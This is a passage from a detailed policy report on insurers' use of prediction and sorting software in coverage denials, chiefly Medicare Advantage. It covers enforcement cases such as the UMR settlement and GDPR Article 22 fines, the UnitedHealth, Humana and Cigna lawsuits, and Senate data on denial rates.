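That report predates the 2024 rules. Two reports from June 2026 cover requests made in June 2024, six months after the rules took effect. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that 19 companies refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of those appealed.

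For every 1,000 refusals, patients or providers appealed 180 and won 171, so the companies reversed about 17% of their own refusals. The share of mistakes could be much higher because nobody challenged the other 820, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Under the Medicare rules, a suitable clinician should have reviewed each of those refusals before the company issued it. Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility refusals. Some reversals may reflect documents that arrived only with the appeal, or a company's decision that a dispute was not worth the trouble, but a rate this high makes it hard to believe that the first review was careful.

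The contractor naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for companies that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and the companies reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. HHS OIG asked whether contractors get enough training and oversight, but did not attribute the figures to software. The figures also cover admission, not the length of a stay. Ms Keller's plan approved her admission without difficulty, so they would not include the refusal she received.

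Companies refused requests for costlier care more often, but reversed those refusals less often on appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that companies refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that companies reversed 36% of the long-term care hospital refusals and 43% of the rehabilitation refusals on appeal. For rehabilitation, the share reversed ranged from 14% at one company to 86% at another. This range could reflect differences in the companies' first reviews, their patients or their willingness to reverse a refusal.

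The inspector general urged CMS to find out why companies and contractors differ so much, and to regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor decided it. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. The inspector general still lists the data recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due on 7 December 2026. Until CMS collects this data, it will struggle to detect these patterns without a special investigation.

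### The case against UMR

The clearest American case about missing individual review is the Department of Labor's July 2023 ERISA lawsuit against UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary. UMR processes claims for self-insured employer plans, and served at least 2,136 of them when it was sued. The case did not involve Medicare, and no one has alleged that it involved AI.

Part of the case concerned urine drug tests. The plans covered these when they were medically necessary, so somebody had to decide whether each patient needed one. In its *Complaint* (2023), the US Department of Labor alleged that UMR applied no standard and refused every claim for three years from August 2015. UMR notified patients that their tests were not "medically necessary". In August 2018, it began paying for tests in emergency rooms and urgent care centres, because it had found that patients who appealed emergency-room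 refusals won 98% of the time. It continued to refuse claims for all other tests.

The other part concerned emergency care. For about 371 plans, UMR allegedly compared the diagnosis codes on a bill with a list of conditions it counted as emergencies, and refused the claim if none matched, without considering anything else. The legal test is whether a "prudent layperson", someone with average medical knowledge, could reasonably have thought the symptoms were an emergency. A man who goes to hospital with crushing chest pain meets that test even if he turns out to have heartburn, but his bill carries a code for heartburn. UMR's employer clients never saw the lists. Patients could challenge a refusal by telephone, but UMR didn't tell them so.

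After several days of mediation, the parties agreed to a settlement, which a federal court had approved by March 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025) gives an account). UMR admitted no wrongdoing. The terms appear in the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025):

- Payments must total at least $20.25 million.
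- Each refused drug test brings the patient $68.85, and up to $103.27 more with proof of having paid a larger bill.
- UMR must process emergency claims again for its current clients' plans. Members of former clients' plans can recover up to $353.22 per claim if they send receipts in time.
- UMR must pay the government a penalty of 10% of the drug-test payments, reduced from 20%.
- UMR may not return to either practice unless the law changes, and must then give 60 days' notice.

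These terms cost UMR much less than the headline figure because the order lets the company charge the patients' payments to its employer clients, whose plans should have covered the claims. UMR itself pays the penalty and the administrative costs. If the patients' payments totaled exactly $20.25 million and were all for drug tests, the penalty would be about $2 million. The order also bans two specific practices but doesn't require anyone at UMR to read future claims individually.

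The case still shows that a regulator can enforce individual review without a law on AI or a rule requiring a human reviewer. The Department relied on UMR's duties to act prudently, follow the plans' terms and give patients proper reasons. It also had unusually simple evidence. When a company refuses every claim of one kind, the pattern rules out individual assessment, so investigators don't need to know what a reviewer was thinking. A plan that refused 60% of the claims after a quick glance would be much harder to catch.

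### What states can do

State insurance regulators could not easily have brought the UMR case, because ERISA exempts self-insured plans from most state insurance law. They have considerable powers over the plans they do regulate, including access to insurers' AI records under guidance based on the NAIC's bulletin. Attorneys general in all 50 states can also use general laws against unfair or deceptive practices, and some of these laws let consumers sue directly.

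It is much less clear how often states have used these powers against a missing or nominal review. KFF's survey describes the powers but does not count orders, fines or examinations, so it is not evidence that there have been none. Some of the statutes, such as Washington's and Arizona's, are too new to have produced many cases. California's Department of Managed Health Care, which licenses health plans, has been able to enforce the Physicians Make Decisions Act since January 2025, so a lack of cases there would be stronger evidence that the requirement is not being enforced.

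The NAIC has been developing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to make examinations more consistent and planned to pilot it in a group of states in 2026. The tool is a set of standard questions about how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs its AI systems, and which systems carry the most risk. The answers could help examiners decide which system to examine, but examiners would still need the access logs and a sample of files to learn whether reviewers opened patients' charts.

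Fines may not change much even where states impose them. Chatlani (2025), in *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*, notes that large insurers can easily afford them. Pennsylvania has tried to correct refusals directly. Since January 2024, people there have been able to request an independent review online, and the insurer must cover the service if the reviewers decide that the plan should. In the first year, the state overturned half of the 517 refusals submitted.

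This approach helps patients without anyone having to prove that the insurer's reviewer was careless. But it depends on patients appealing, and few do. Chatlani, citing KFF's figures, reports that insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces denied 73 million in-network claims in 2023 and that patients appealed 1% of them.

### Fines and orders under Article 22

European regulators can fine a company that breaches Article 22 of the GDPR up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The known fines are well below that limit, and several were for failing to explain automated decisions rather than for making them without human involvement.

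Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has come closest to enforcing human review itself. In June 2021, it acted against Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group that used algorithms to rate couriers and could exclude them from work. Foodinho had no procedure for couriers to obtain human intervention, according to Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023), or to give their side or contest a decision, according to GRC World Forums. The Garante fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to protect couriers' rights and check the accuracy of its system.

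The first fine and order evidently did not bring Foodinho into compliance. Three years later, in November 2024, the Garante fined the company €5 million for illegally processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes the earlier fine for similar breaches and describes the standardized messages that couriers received when the company blocked their accounts. EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights* lists a breach of Article 22 among the findings. The Garante ordered the company to provide human intervention in algorithmic decisions and prohibited it from processing couriers' biometric data. Foodinho did not contest the order. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, it arranged to pay a reduced sum and got 90 more days to make the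 changes.

The Garante also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in 2021, in a case affecting about 8,000 riders. Deliveroo used an automated system to rate them and assign their work. Law firm commentary on JD Supra emphasizes that the company collected too much data and did not explain the algorithms that assigned orders and shifts. Better explanations would help a rider challenge a decision but would not put a person in charge of making it.

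Hamburg's case was even more clearly about explanation. In 2025, its data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a company €492,000 in a case about automated decisions on credit card applications, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025). The commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, lists the case under insufficient transparency. The commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) stresses that when applicants ask, a company must give them meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it. Sweden's 2022 fine against Klarna also concerned transparency.

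The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically rejected a customer because of a credit assessment by the agency KSV1870. The customer complained through the privacy group noyb to Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025). In September 2025, the authority ruled that KSV1870's automatic calculation and transmission of the risk score was a prohibited decision under Article 22, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The ruling follows the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment. The authority also restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more about it. These measures could affect a scoring business more than a modest fine would.

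No regulator in these cases had to prove that a human review was merely symbolic. Foodinho had no procedure for human intervention, and Unsere Wasserkraft's rejection was automatic. The Austrian authority challenged AMAS, a system for job seekers in which people made the final decision, and eventually lost. Drivers, not a regulator, persuaded the Amsterdam judges that Uber's reviews were symbolic.

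### Compliance, or breaches that nobody can see?

Cases may be scarce because most companies comply. CMS audited companies that cover most Medicare Advantage enrollees and found that they generally used suitable clinicians for refusals. This is plausible, since a company can meet the clinician requirement fairly cheaply. KFF notes that many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization refusals that involve clinical questions, although the pledge was voluntary.

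If companies generally complied with the duty to use the patient's own facts, reviewers who reread their refusals should uphold most of them. In the 2022 report, the inspector general's experts upheld 87% of the prior authorization refusals they reread, which is some evidence of compliance. The figures for June 2024 suggest the opposite, but they cover only refusals that somebody appealed.

The other explanation is that breaches are common but invisible from outside. This fits the cases regulators have won, which were against companies that refused every request of a certain type or offered no human intervention. A careless review may leave no trace in the file, and patients who win an appeal usually get their care without learning how the first reviewer decided.

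CMS's auditors found reviewers who had overlooked relevant information. CMS reported the problem two years in a row and offered advice, but its published fines were for other violations. At least in Medicare Advantage, then, the lack of recorded penalties for inadequate review is not entirely due to the difficulty of detecting it. It also partly reflects what CMS chooses to penalize, or what is easy to penalize under its penalty formula.

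Companies probably comply with the duty to involve a clinician in most cases, and probably nobody knows how often they breach the duty to consider the individual. Independent clinicians could give a much better idea by rereading the files for a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general's experts did something similar for the 2022 report, and CMS's auditors could draw the sample from the lists of decisions they already collect.

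## What have lawsuits over missing review achieved?

Since 2023, patients have also sued three of the largest US health insurers, UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, alleging that they let software replace a clinician's review. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the industry, reported in late September that all three were still defending these suits. No court has yet decided whether any of the reviews was adequate.

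### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. His UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan paid for his nursing care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to continue the care until he died a year later. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. A few named patients are asking to represent everyone in the same position.

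The case is about nH Predict, which came from naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020. As the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes it, nH Predict works like the tool in Ms Keller's case. It uses a database of six million patients to estimate how long someone should need care, and gives a target discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment, set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

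The plaintiffs base their allegations about the targets and the discipline largely on investigations by STAT, a health news outlet. The complaint in *Barrows v. Humana* (2023) makes the same allegation about targets in nearly the same words, so it provides little independent confirmation.

The plaintiffs allege that Mr Lokken's physical therapist had recorded weakness and reduced mobility, and that UnitedHealth did not review those notes. But they do not give the date that nH Predict predicted for him. They say that UnitedHealth's employees refuse requests for the tool's reports because the information is proprietary. Without the predicted date, even proof of the 1% target would not show that the software ended his care on 20 July.

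Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that after each refusal she asked for the name of the doctor who had made the decision, and that UnitedHealth would not tell her. If that is true, it weakens the argument that a professional's signature creates accountability, because a physician has less reason to worry about answering for a refusal if the patient can't find out who made it.

The outside bodies that hear Medicare appeals sometimes ruled against the patients. Ms Kell won her first appeal and lost a later one, while Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost theirs. Some of the refusals may therefore have been medically defensible, but we would still not know how UnitedHealth reached them.

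### What UnitedHealth says it does

According to the judge's summary, UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all when it first asked the court to dismiss the case. It may have meant only that it did not use the tool to decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool's use in some detail, relying on sworn declarations by Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler.

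On this account, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals. About 1,500 of them handle patients who are already in a facility. A coordinator may approve more care but not refuse it. If the coordinator cannot tell whether the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. The director reviews the patient's clinical information, applies Medicare's criteria and decides without relying on nH Predict.

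UnitedHealth presents the tool as a planning aid. Besides the length of stay, it estimates how much function a patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. A coordinator who expects Ms Keller to leave in two weeks can use that time to arrange home care and order safety devices.

Coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. UnitedHealth says the coordinator remains responsible for the schedule and uses clinical judgment to set it.

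Sworn evidence is stronger than an allegation, but nobody had questioned these witnesses under oath by August 2026, when UnitedHealth told the court that no fact depositions had taken place. The number of physicians, 122, is also hard to interpret without knowing their caseloads, because a physician could carefully review five cases a day but not 100.

### How both accounts could be true

Suppose a coordinator looks after 50 patients and nH Predict predicts 17 days for each, or 850 days in total. A 1% target would allow the group to stay a total of 8.5 days longer than predicted. If Ms Keller needed 28 days, her 11 extra days alone would put the coordinator over the target.

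The coordinator cannot refuse her care, but can review her case early and send it to a medical director if there is any doubt. Suppose the directors never see the prediction and end care in four of every ten cases they receive. If they keep refusing at that rate, a coordinator who refers 20 patients instead of 10 produces eight refusals instead of four. A physician who had read the chart would make each refusal, but the prediction would still have determined how many patients were refused.

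In that situation, UnitedHealth could truthfully swear that only physicians deny care and that those physicians do not rely on nH Predict. The plaintiffs could also be right that the tool, backed by pressure on staff, shortened stays.

This explanation fits UnitedHealth's statement to the court that thousands of current and former employees, both directors and coordinators, had been involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. Only about 122 directors are now on staff, so most of those thousands must be coordinators. Coordinators evidently have some part in ending care, even if they cannot order it.

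To test the explanation, somebody would have to compare how often and how early coordinators referred patients before and after they began using nH Predict, and find out whether the coordinators' pay or jobs depended on the predictions. Even strong evidence of such pressure might not win the case, because the court has limited what the plaintiffs can still argue.

### Why most of the claims failed

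The plaintiffs brought seven state-law claims. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss them on two grounds, and in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim rejected the first and largely accepted the second (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy, so the ruling contains no finding about what UnitedHealth did.

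The first ground was exhaustion, the rule that a patient must finish Medicare's own appeals before going to court. None of the plaintiffs had done so. They argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions, not the refusals themselves, but the judge held that their claims still arose from refusals of benefits, so the rule applied.

He nevertheless excused them from it. Patients who could not pay for care while they appealed might suffer harm that later payment would not repair, and several allegedly got worse or died. He also found that further appeals would be futile if two allegations were true:

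- When a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately issued another refusal.
- When an appeal got close to the final stage, UnitedHealth paid the claim, so that no case ever reached a court.

Ms Kell's experience illustrates the first allegation. An outside reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent her a second refusal the day before. It sent a third on 5 October, and this time she lost the appeal.

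The waiver may not help many other patients, because it depends on what these plaintiffs allege about UnitedHealth. The federal appeals court for the region also has not settled whether a patient must satisfy every part of the test for excusing exhaustion, so another judge could disagree with Tunheim on the same facts.

The second ground, that federal Medicare law preempts state law, ended five of the seven claims. Three of those five relied on statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California that, as Tunheim read them, essentially require insurers to use reasonable standards for evaluating insurance claims promptly and individually. Sections 422.101 and 422.566 of the Medicare rules already regulate how plans decide coverage, so patients could not enforce the similar state duties.

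The plaintiffs also argued that state law could fill in details that federal law left open. Tunheim replied that section 422.101 was already fairly specific about what a plan must consider. In this case, the federal requirement for individual review therefore protected the insurer from state claims about such review. That leaves enforcement largely to CMS, which lists no fines for this kind of breach from its oversight in 2024 or 2025.

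The insurance bad faith claim failed for a similar reason. To decide it, the court would have had to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable, which the Medicare rules govern. If other courts follow this ruling, Schwarcz's proposal that courts treat heavily automated denials as evidence of bad faith would not help Medicare Advantage patients.

### A claim about a promise

Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions on members' care, and did not mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim held that a court would not need to apply the Medicare rules to compare this promise with what UnitedHealth did.

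UnitedHealth asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the contract claims would also require the court to assess whether the company had complied with Medicare law. The judge refused in June 2025 but confirmed that the claims covered only breaches of the plan documents.

The court is therefore considering whether UnitedHealth kept its promise, not whether it followed the federal rule, and the two differ in ways that could help either side. Section 422.101 requires a plan to consider particular things, such as the notes of those giving care. The promise specifies who makes decisions and that these depend on whether care is appropriate and covered. A physician who glanced at a screen and signed might satisfy a literal reading of the promise. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that merely approving a prediction is not making a decision. Distinguishing nominal from real review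 poses much the same problem under any other law.

The wording also covers more people than physicians. Coordinators are licensed health professionals, so UnitedHealth could argue that they are clinical services staff. If the software's prediction affected who lost care by changing when coordinators reviewed patients and whom they referred, the company might still have kept its promise.

The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth also promised to give members accurate written reasons for a refusal. UnitedHealth replies that its documents promise only a written explanation of a refusal, and that CMS already regulates the notices patients receive when their nursing coverage ends.

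An insurer that wanted to avoid such claims could remove any description of who makes decisions from its contracts, or tell members that it uses predictive software to schedule reviews. This would not undo promises in earlier years' contracts, and the proposed class goes back to November 2019. The federal rule would also still forbid the insurer from ending care based on a prediction alone. But a patient whose coverage ended under the new wording would probably have no contract claim of this kind. Under Tunheim's reasoning, federal law preempts the main state-law alternatives, so the patient would be left with Medicare's appeals and any enforcement by CMS.

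### What the court made UnitedHealth disclose

After the ruling, the two sides disagreed about discovery, when each must give the other relevant evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse the named plaintiffs' care. If it had not, it could seek to end the case early. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the plan in September 2025 and let the plaintiffs investigate the treatment of the whole proposed class.

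By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced about 5,500 documents but objected to many other requests. On 9 March, Elkins settled most of those disputes in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Records on nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Records on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
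| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and who built it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Records on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and the savings it expected | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into AI and post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
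| Pressure on staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Names and contact details of those who decided on notices for 300 patients, and the names of those who trained staff to use the tool | The names of thousands of others |

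The records on pay and discipline are probably the most useful for this case because they could confirm or disprove the alleged 1% target, which so far rests mainly on press reports. Elkins also allowed the plaintiffs to seek records from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for its Medicare Advantage plans. This lets them compare practices before and after, and Elkins cited a Senate report on UnitedHealth's refusal rates as one reason the comparison was relevant.

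The plaintiffs probably do not need the source code. To learn whether predictions influenced refusals, they need the predicted and actual end dates for many patients, and evidence of who saw the predictions and when. The code could help explain why a prediction was wrong, but the surviving claims do not depend on that.

UnitedHealth missed the first deadline, 30 March. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* reports that the company blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. The plaintiffs did not oppose the extra month, provided they got more time for their own experts.

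This information goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and other patients, regulators and researchers will see only what the parties later file openly or present at a trial. Even so, the court has given the lawyers access to evidence that a patient appealing alone could not obtain. They are now entitled to the names behind 300 patients' notices, while Ms Kell could not get one doctor's name.

### What is a missing review worth?

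If the plaintiffs prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise, they must also prove what they lost as a result. Suppose Ms Keller's plan never gave her a proper review, but a careful physician would have ended her coverage on the same day. She lost the review she was promised, but it is hard to say that the missing review is why she had to pay for a bed.

The plaintiffs' answer avoids re-examining every medical decision. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid too much for insurance because it lacked the review they had been promised. They call the overpayment a "price premium". Alternatively, they seek compensation for the broken promises themselves.

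Ms Kell paid $130 a month for her plan and says she spent about $10,000 on care. If a court decided that the missing review made the plan worth 10% less, a figure invented for this example, she would recover $156 for a year. Damages calculated this way would do little for the patients who were hurt most, but if a million members had each overpaid by $156, UnitedHealth would owe $156 million, which could deter an insurer. Overpayment would be harder to calculate for members whose plans charged no premium, and UnitedHealth says there are many.

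UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) raises another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which bars people from using ordinary state-law claims to challenge prices that a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage plans submit bids to CMS each year, and CMS approves or rejects their rates. UnitedHealth argues that the plaintiffs are now challenging those approved rates, because they claim the company misled CMS and was overpaid.

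The plaintiffs replied that they had disclosed the theory in 2024 and that the company had waited too long to respond. They also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not bar claims about a practice the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator. If the court takes the same approach, the result could depend on what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict. To find out, the plaintiffs have asked for its bids from 2017 onward.

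The US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence on 1 September 2026 (*Minute Entry*, 2026), but did not decide whether the defence would succeed.

The court has not decided whether the case can proceed as a class action either. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines.

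A court can certify a class only if its members share a question that it can answer for all of them at once. Whether UnitedHealth had a policy of replacing physicians with nH Predict would be such a question. If the software mainly influenced when coordinators reviewed patients, UnitedHealth could argue that each patient's case was different. Claiming a price premium would help the plaintiffs, because it treats every member as having bought the same broken promise. If the court refuses to certify a class, few people will find it worthwhile to sue a large insurer over $156, or even $10,000.

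### Humana and Cigna

The suit against Humana concerns the same tool. The *Barrows* plaintiffs allege that Humana worked with naviHealth to set targets for nursing stays and relied on nH Predict instead of individual patients' needs. They too faced the argument that Medicare patients must finish their appeals before suing. The court ruled on that question in August 2025, six months after Tunheim's decision, but Humana was still defending the suit a year later.

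The requirement to exhaust appeals before suing has therefore not stopped either Medicare case so far. But plaintiffs suing another insurer could not rely on the reasoning in *Lokken* alone, because they would need to explain why appeals against that company were pointless. An insurer that accepted its losses on appeal and did not send new refusals would be in a stronger position than UnitedHealth.

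*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a California federal court, concerns software called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which groups claims whose codes do not match into batches for a medical director to refuse. ProPublica reported in 2023 that physicians spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals over two months. At that speed, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 100 hours of physicians' time.

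Cigna replied that PXDX is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost services. It also said that the check happens after treatment, so patients do not lose care. That timing distinguishes the case from *Lokken*, where refusals forced people to leave a facility or pay to stay. However, a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may still receive a bill.

The speed of Cigna's reviews is much stronger evidence of review in name only than anything yet public about UnitedHealth's physicians. However, Cigna could argue that its reviewers had nothing to read if the codes alone settled whether the plan covered a test. The strength of that argument depends on what the plan promised.

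Under Cigna's plans, a medical director was to determine medical necessity, which is narrower than UnitedHealth's reference to staff and physicians. In March 2025, the judge let the case continue because a director's approval of an algorithm's result might not be the determination that members were promised. As in *Lokken*, the court decided only that the claim could proceed, not that Cigna had broken the plans' terms.

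The same ruling removed some plaintiffs because they lacked proof that PXDX had been used on their claims. Refusal letters do not normally reveal which software an insurer used, so people may have to show which tool was involved before they can get the records that would prove it. The *Lokken* plaintiffs face a similar difficulty, since they will eventually have to connect nH Predict to particular refusals. But they reached discovery with their claims intact and can now look for that connection in UnitedHealth's files.

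### What patients have gained so far

The clearest gain from these lawsuits is disclosure. UnitedHealth has explained in a public filing, because of *Lokken*, that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule the reviews that can end a patient's care. The federal rules do not require a plan to tell Ms Keller this, and neither notice of termination has to mention it.

The insurers have also had to pay legal fees and spend staff time on the suits. UnitedHealth searched the files of 16 people and had nearly 38,000 documents to review even before the March order. This is a small expense for a company of its size, and UnitedHealth has not had to pay the *Lokken* plaintiffs damages. In the UMR case, by contrast, the Department of Labor obtained a settlement that included payments to patients.

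There is little evidence that the suits have changed how insurers review claims. UnitedHealth says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, six months before the *Lokken* plaintiffs sued. STAT's first investigation, published in March 2023, or the new coverage rule CMS adopted in April could have prompted the change, or the company may have had another reason. The company still uses the tool for patients already in nursing facilities, which is where Ms Keller would encounter it.

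The suits have at least blamed the companies and not individual reviewers, whom Green worried human oversight could leave taking the blame. But UnitedHealth's main defence is that its physicians made every refusal. If the court accepts this without asking what determined which patients' cases the physicians reviewed, having human reviewers will have protected the company from responsibility for its software.

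None of the three courts has ruled on the merits whether a review was adequate, whereas the Amsterdam judges found Uber's inadequate. In *Lokken*, a decision might not come until a trial in December 2027 or later, more than four years after the suit began. Three of the patients who were suing in their own names in April 2024 had died by August 2026, and their estates have taken over their claims.

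## Have denials and other outcomes changed?

The lawsuits have not yet shown whether insurers refuse less care when a clinician has to consider each patient. The best way to find out would be for an insurer to divide, say, 10,000 requests for nursing care at random, letting software refuse care on its own in one half and requiring a clinician to read the patient's record before any refusal in the other. If refusals and patients' health were the same in both halves, the requirement would have made no practical difference.

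The comparison would need to count wrong refusals as well as total refusals. Suppose each half ended with 600 refusals, but independent clinicians judged 200 of them wrong in the half without the requirement and 50 in the half with it. The requirement would have prevented 150 wrong refusals without lowering the total.

No one seems to have run such a test, and a Medicare Advantage plan could not lawfully do so, because the rules forbid refusals without review. The next best approach is to compare people protected by a rule with similar people who are not, before and after it takes effect. Arizona's new statute could allow this, because it generally does not cover self-insured plans, even though the same companies often process claims for both groups. If refusals fell only among the people the statute protects, it would be the most likely reason. The comparison would require figures for each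 group by type of service, which do not seem to be public.

### Refusals before the 2024 rules

The most detailed figures on Medicare Advantage denials come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together, the three companies covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage enrollees.

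UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing facilities alone, its refusal rate rose ninefold, from 1.4% to 12.6%. Its rate for all services rose only slightly, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so a regulator who looked at just the overall rate would have missed these increases.

The company was adopting new software during these years. In early 2021, an internal committee considered a model that approved some requests automatically and sent others to human reviewers. According to the minutes, tests produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The company attributed the increase to reviewers finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. Another tool, which pointed reviewers to the relevant parts of a file, saved six to ten minutes per request.

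Clinicians using the model issued those extra refusals, not the model itself. UnitedHealthcare thought the refusals were correct, and they may have been, but only a clinician with no stake in the result could have confirmed that. Either way, refusals can rise even when humans make every one of them.

naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, took over UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage post-acute care in 2021, and its first full year was 2022, when refusals peaked. But the nursing-facility rate had already nearly tripled in 2020, to 4.1%. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its nursing-facility rate was slightly lower in 2022 (6.3%) than in 2019 (7.1%). CVS's rate stayed between 18% and 20%. naviHealth's software may have contributed to the rise at UnitedHealthcare, but these figures do not isolate its effect.

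Humana refused 49.5% of requests for long-term care hospitals in 2021 and 61.4% in 2022. The clearest potential cause was reviewer training. In late 2021, the company held two sessions on these hospitals, each with more than 120 reviewers, and one session described such a stay as a "high-cost intervention". Some of the increase was a return to normal after the pandemic, when Humana had suspended some approval requirements. The rate had been 57.3% in 2019. The Senate subcommittee found no evidence that software caused the rise. If the training did contribute, a ban on automated refusals would not have prevented that effect, because people were making the decisions.

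CVS's documents show that an insurer can gain much more from refusing care than from saving its reviewers' time. In October 2022, the company estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals of hospital and similar stays would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It also estimated that refusing 225,000 such stays had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. These figures cover all of CVS's insurance, not just Medicare Advantage. Even if a review cost $760, refusing an average stay would still save a large amount, so the cost of review is unlikely to deter refusals of this kind of care.

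CVS also tested a model that would approve admissions automatically. It counted an approval as a mistake if its own staff would have refused the request. Such mistakes made up 5.2% of automatic approvals for post-acute care, compared with 0.5% for acute hospital care. One presentation suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute admissions in Medicare Advantage, against 12.2% of all admissions. CVS did not use the model for decisions in those years, and the version it introduced in 2023 applied only to nursing facilities. But the design illustrates a drawback of requiring human review only for refusals, which is that an insurer can automatically approve cheap requests and send reviewers the requests for the most expensive care.

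CVS's reviewers could see the software's recommendations when they refused care, although the company says it did not direct them to look. In a 2019 document, naviHealth appears to have predicted that one patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. It ended coverage on day 17, according to the patient's lawyer, but a single match could be a coincidence.

The subcommittee's figures end a year before the 2024 rules took effect, so they provide a baseline rather than a test. All three companies said that only people could issue a final refusal during this period. If that is true, human involvement alone did not prevent a large rise in refusals at UnitedHealthcare.

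### Refusals after January 2024

The denial rate rose in the first year of the new rules. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 7.7% of requests in 2024, compared with 6.4% in 2023 and 7.4% in 2022.

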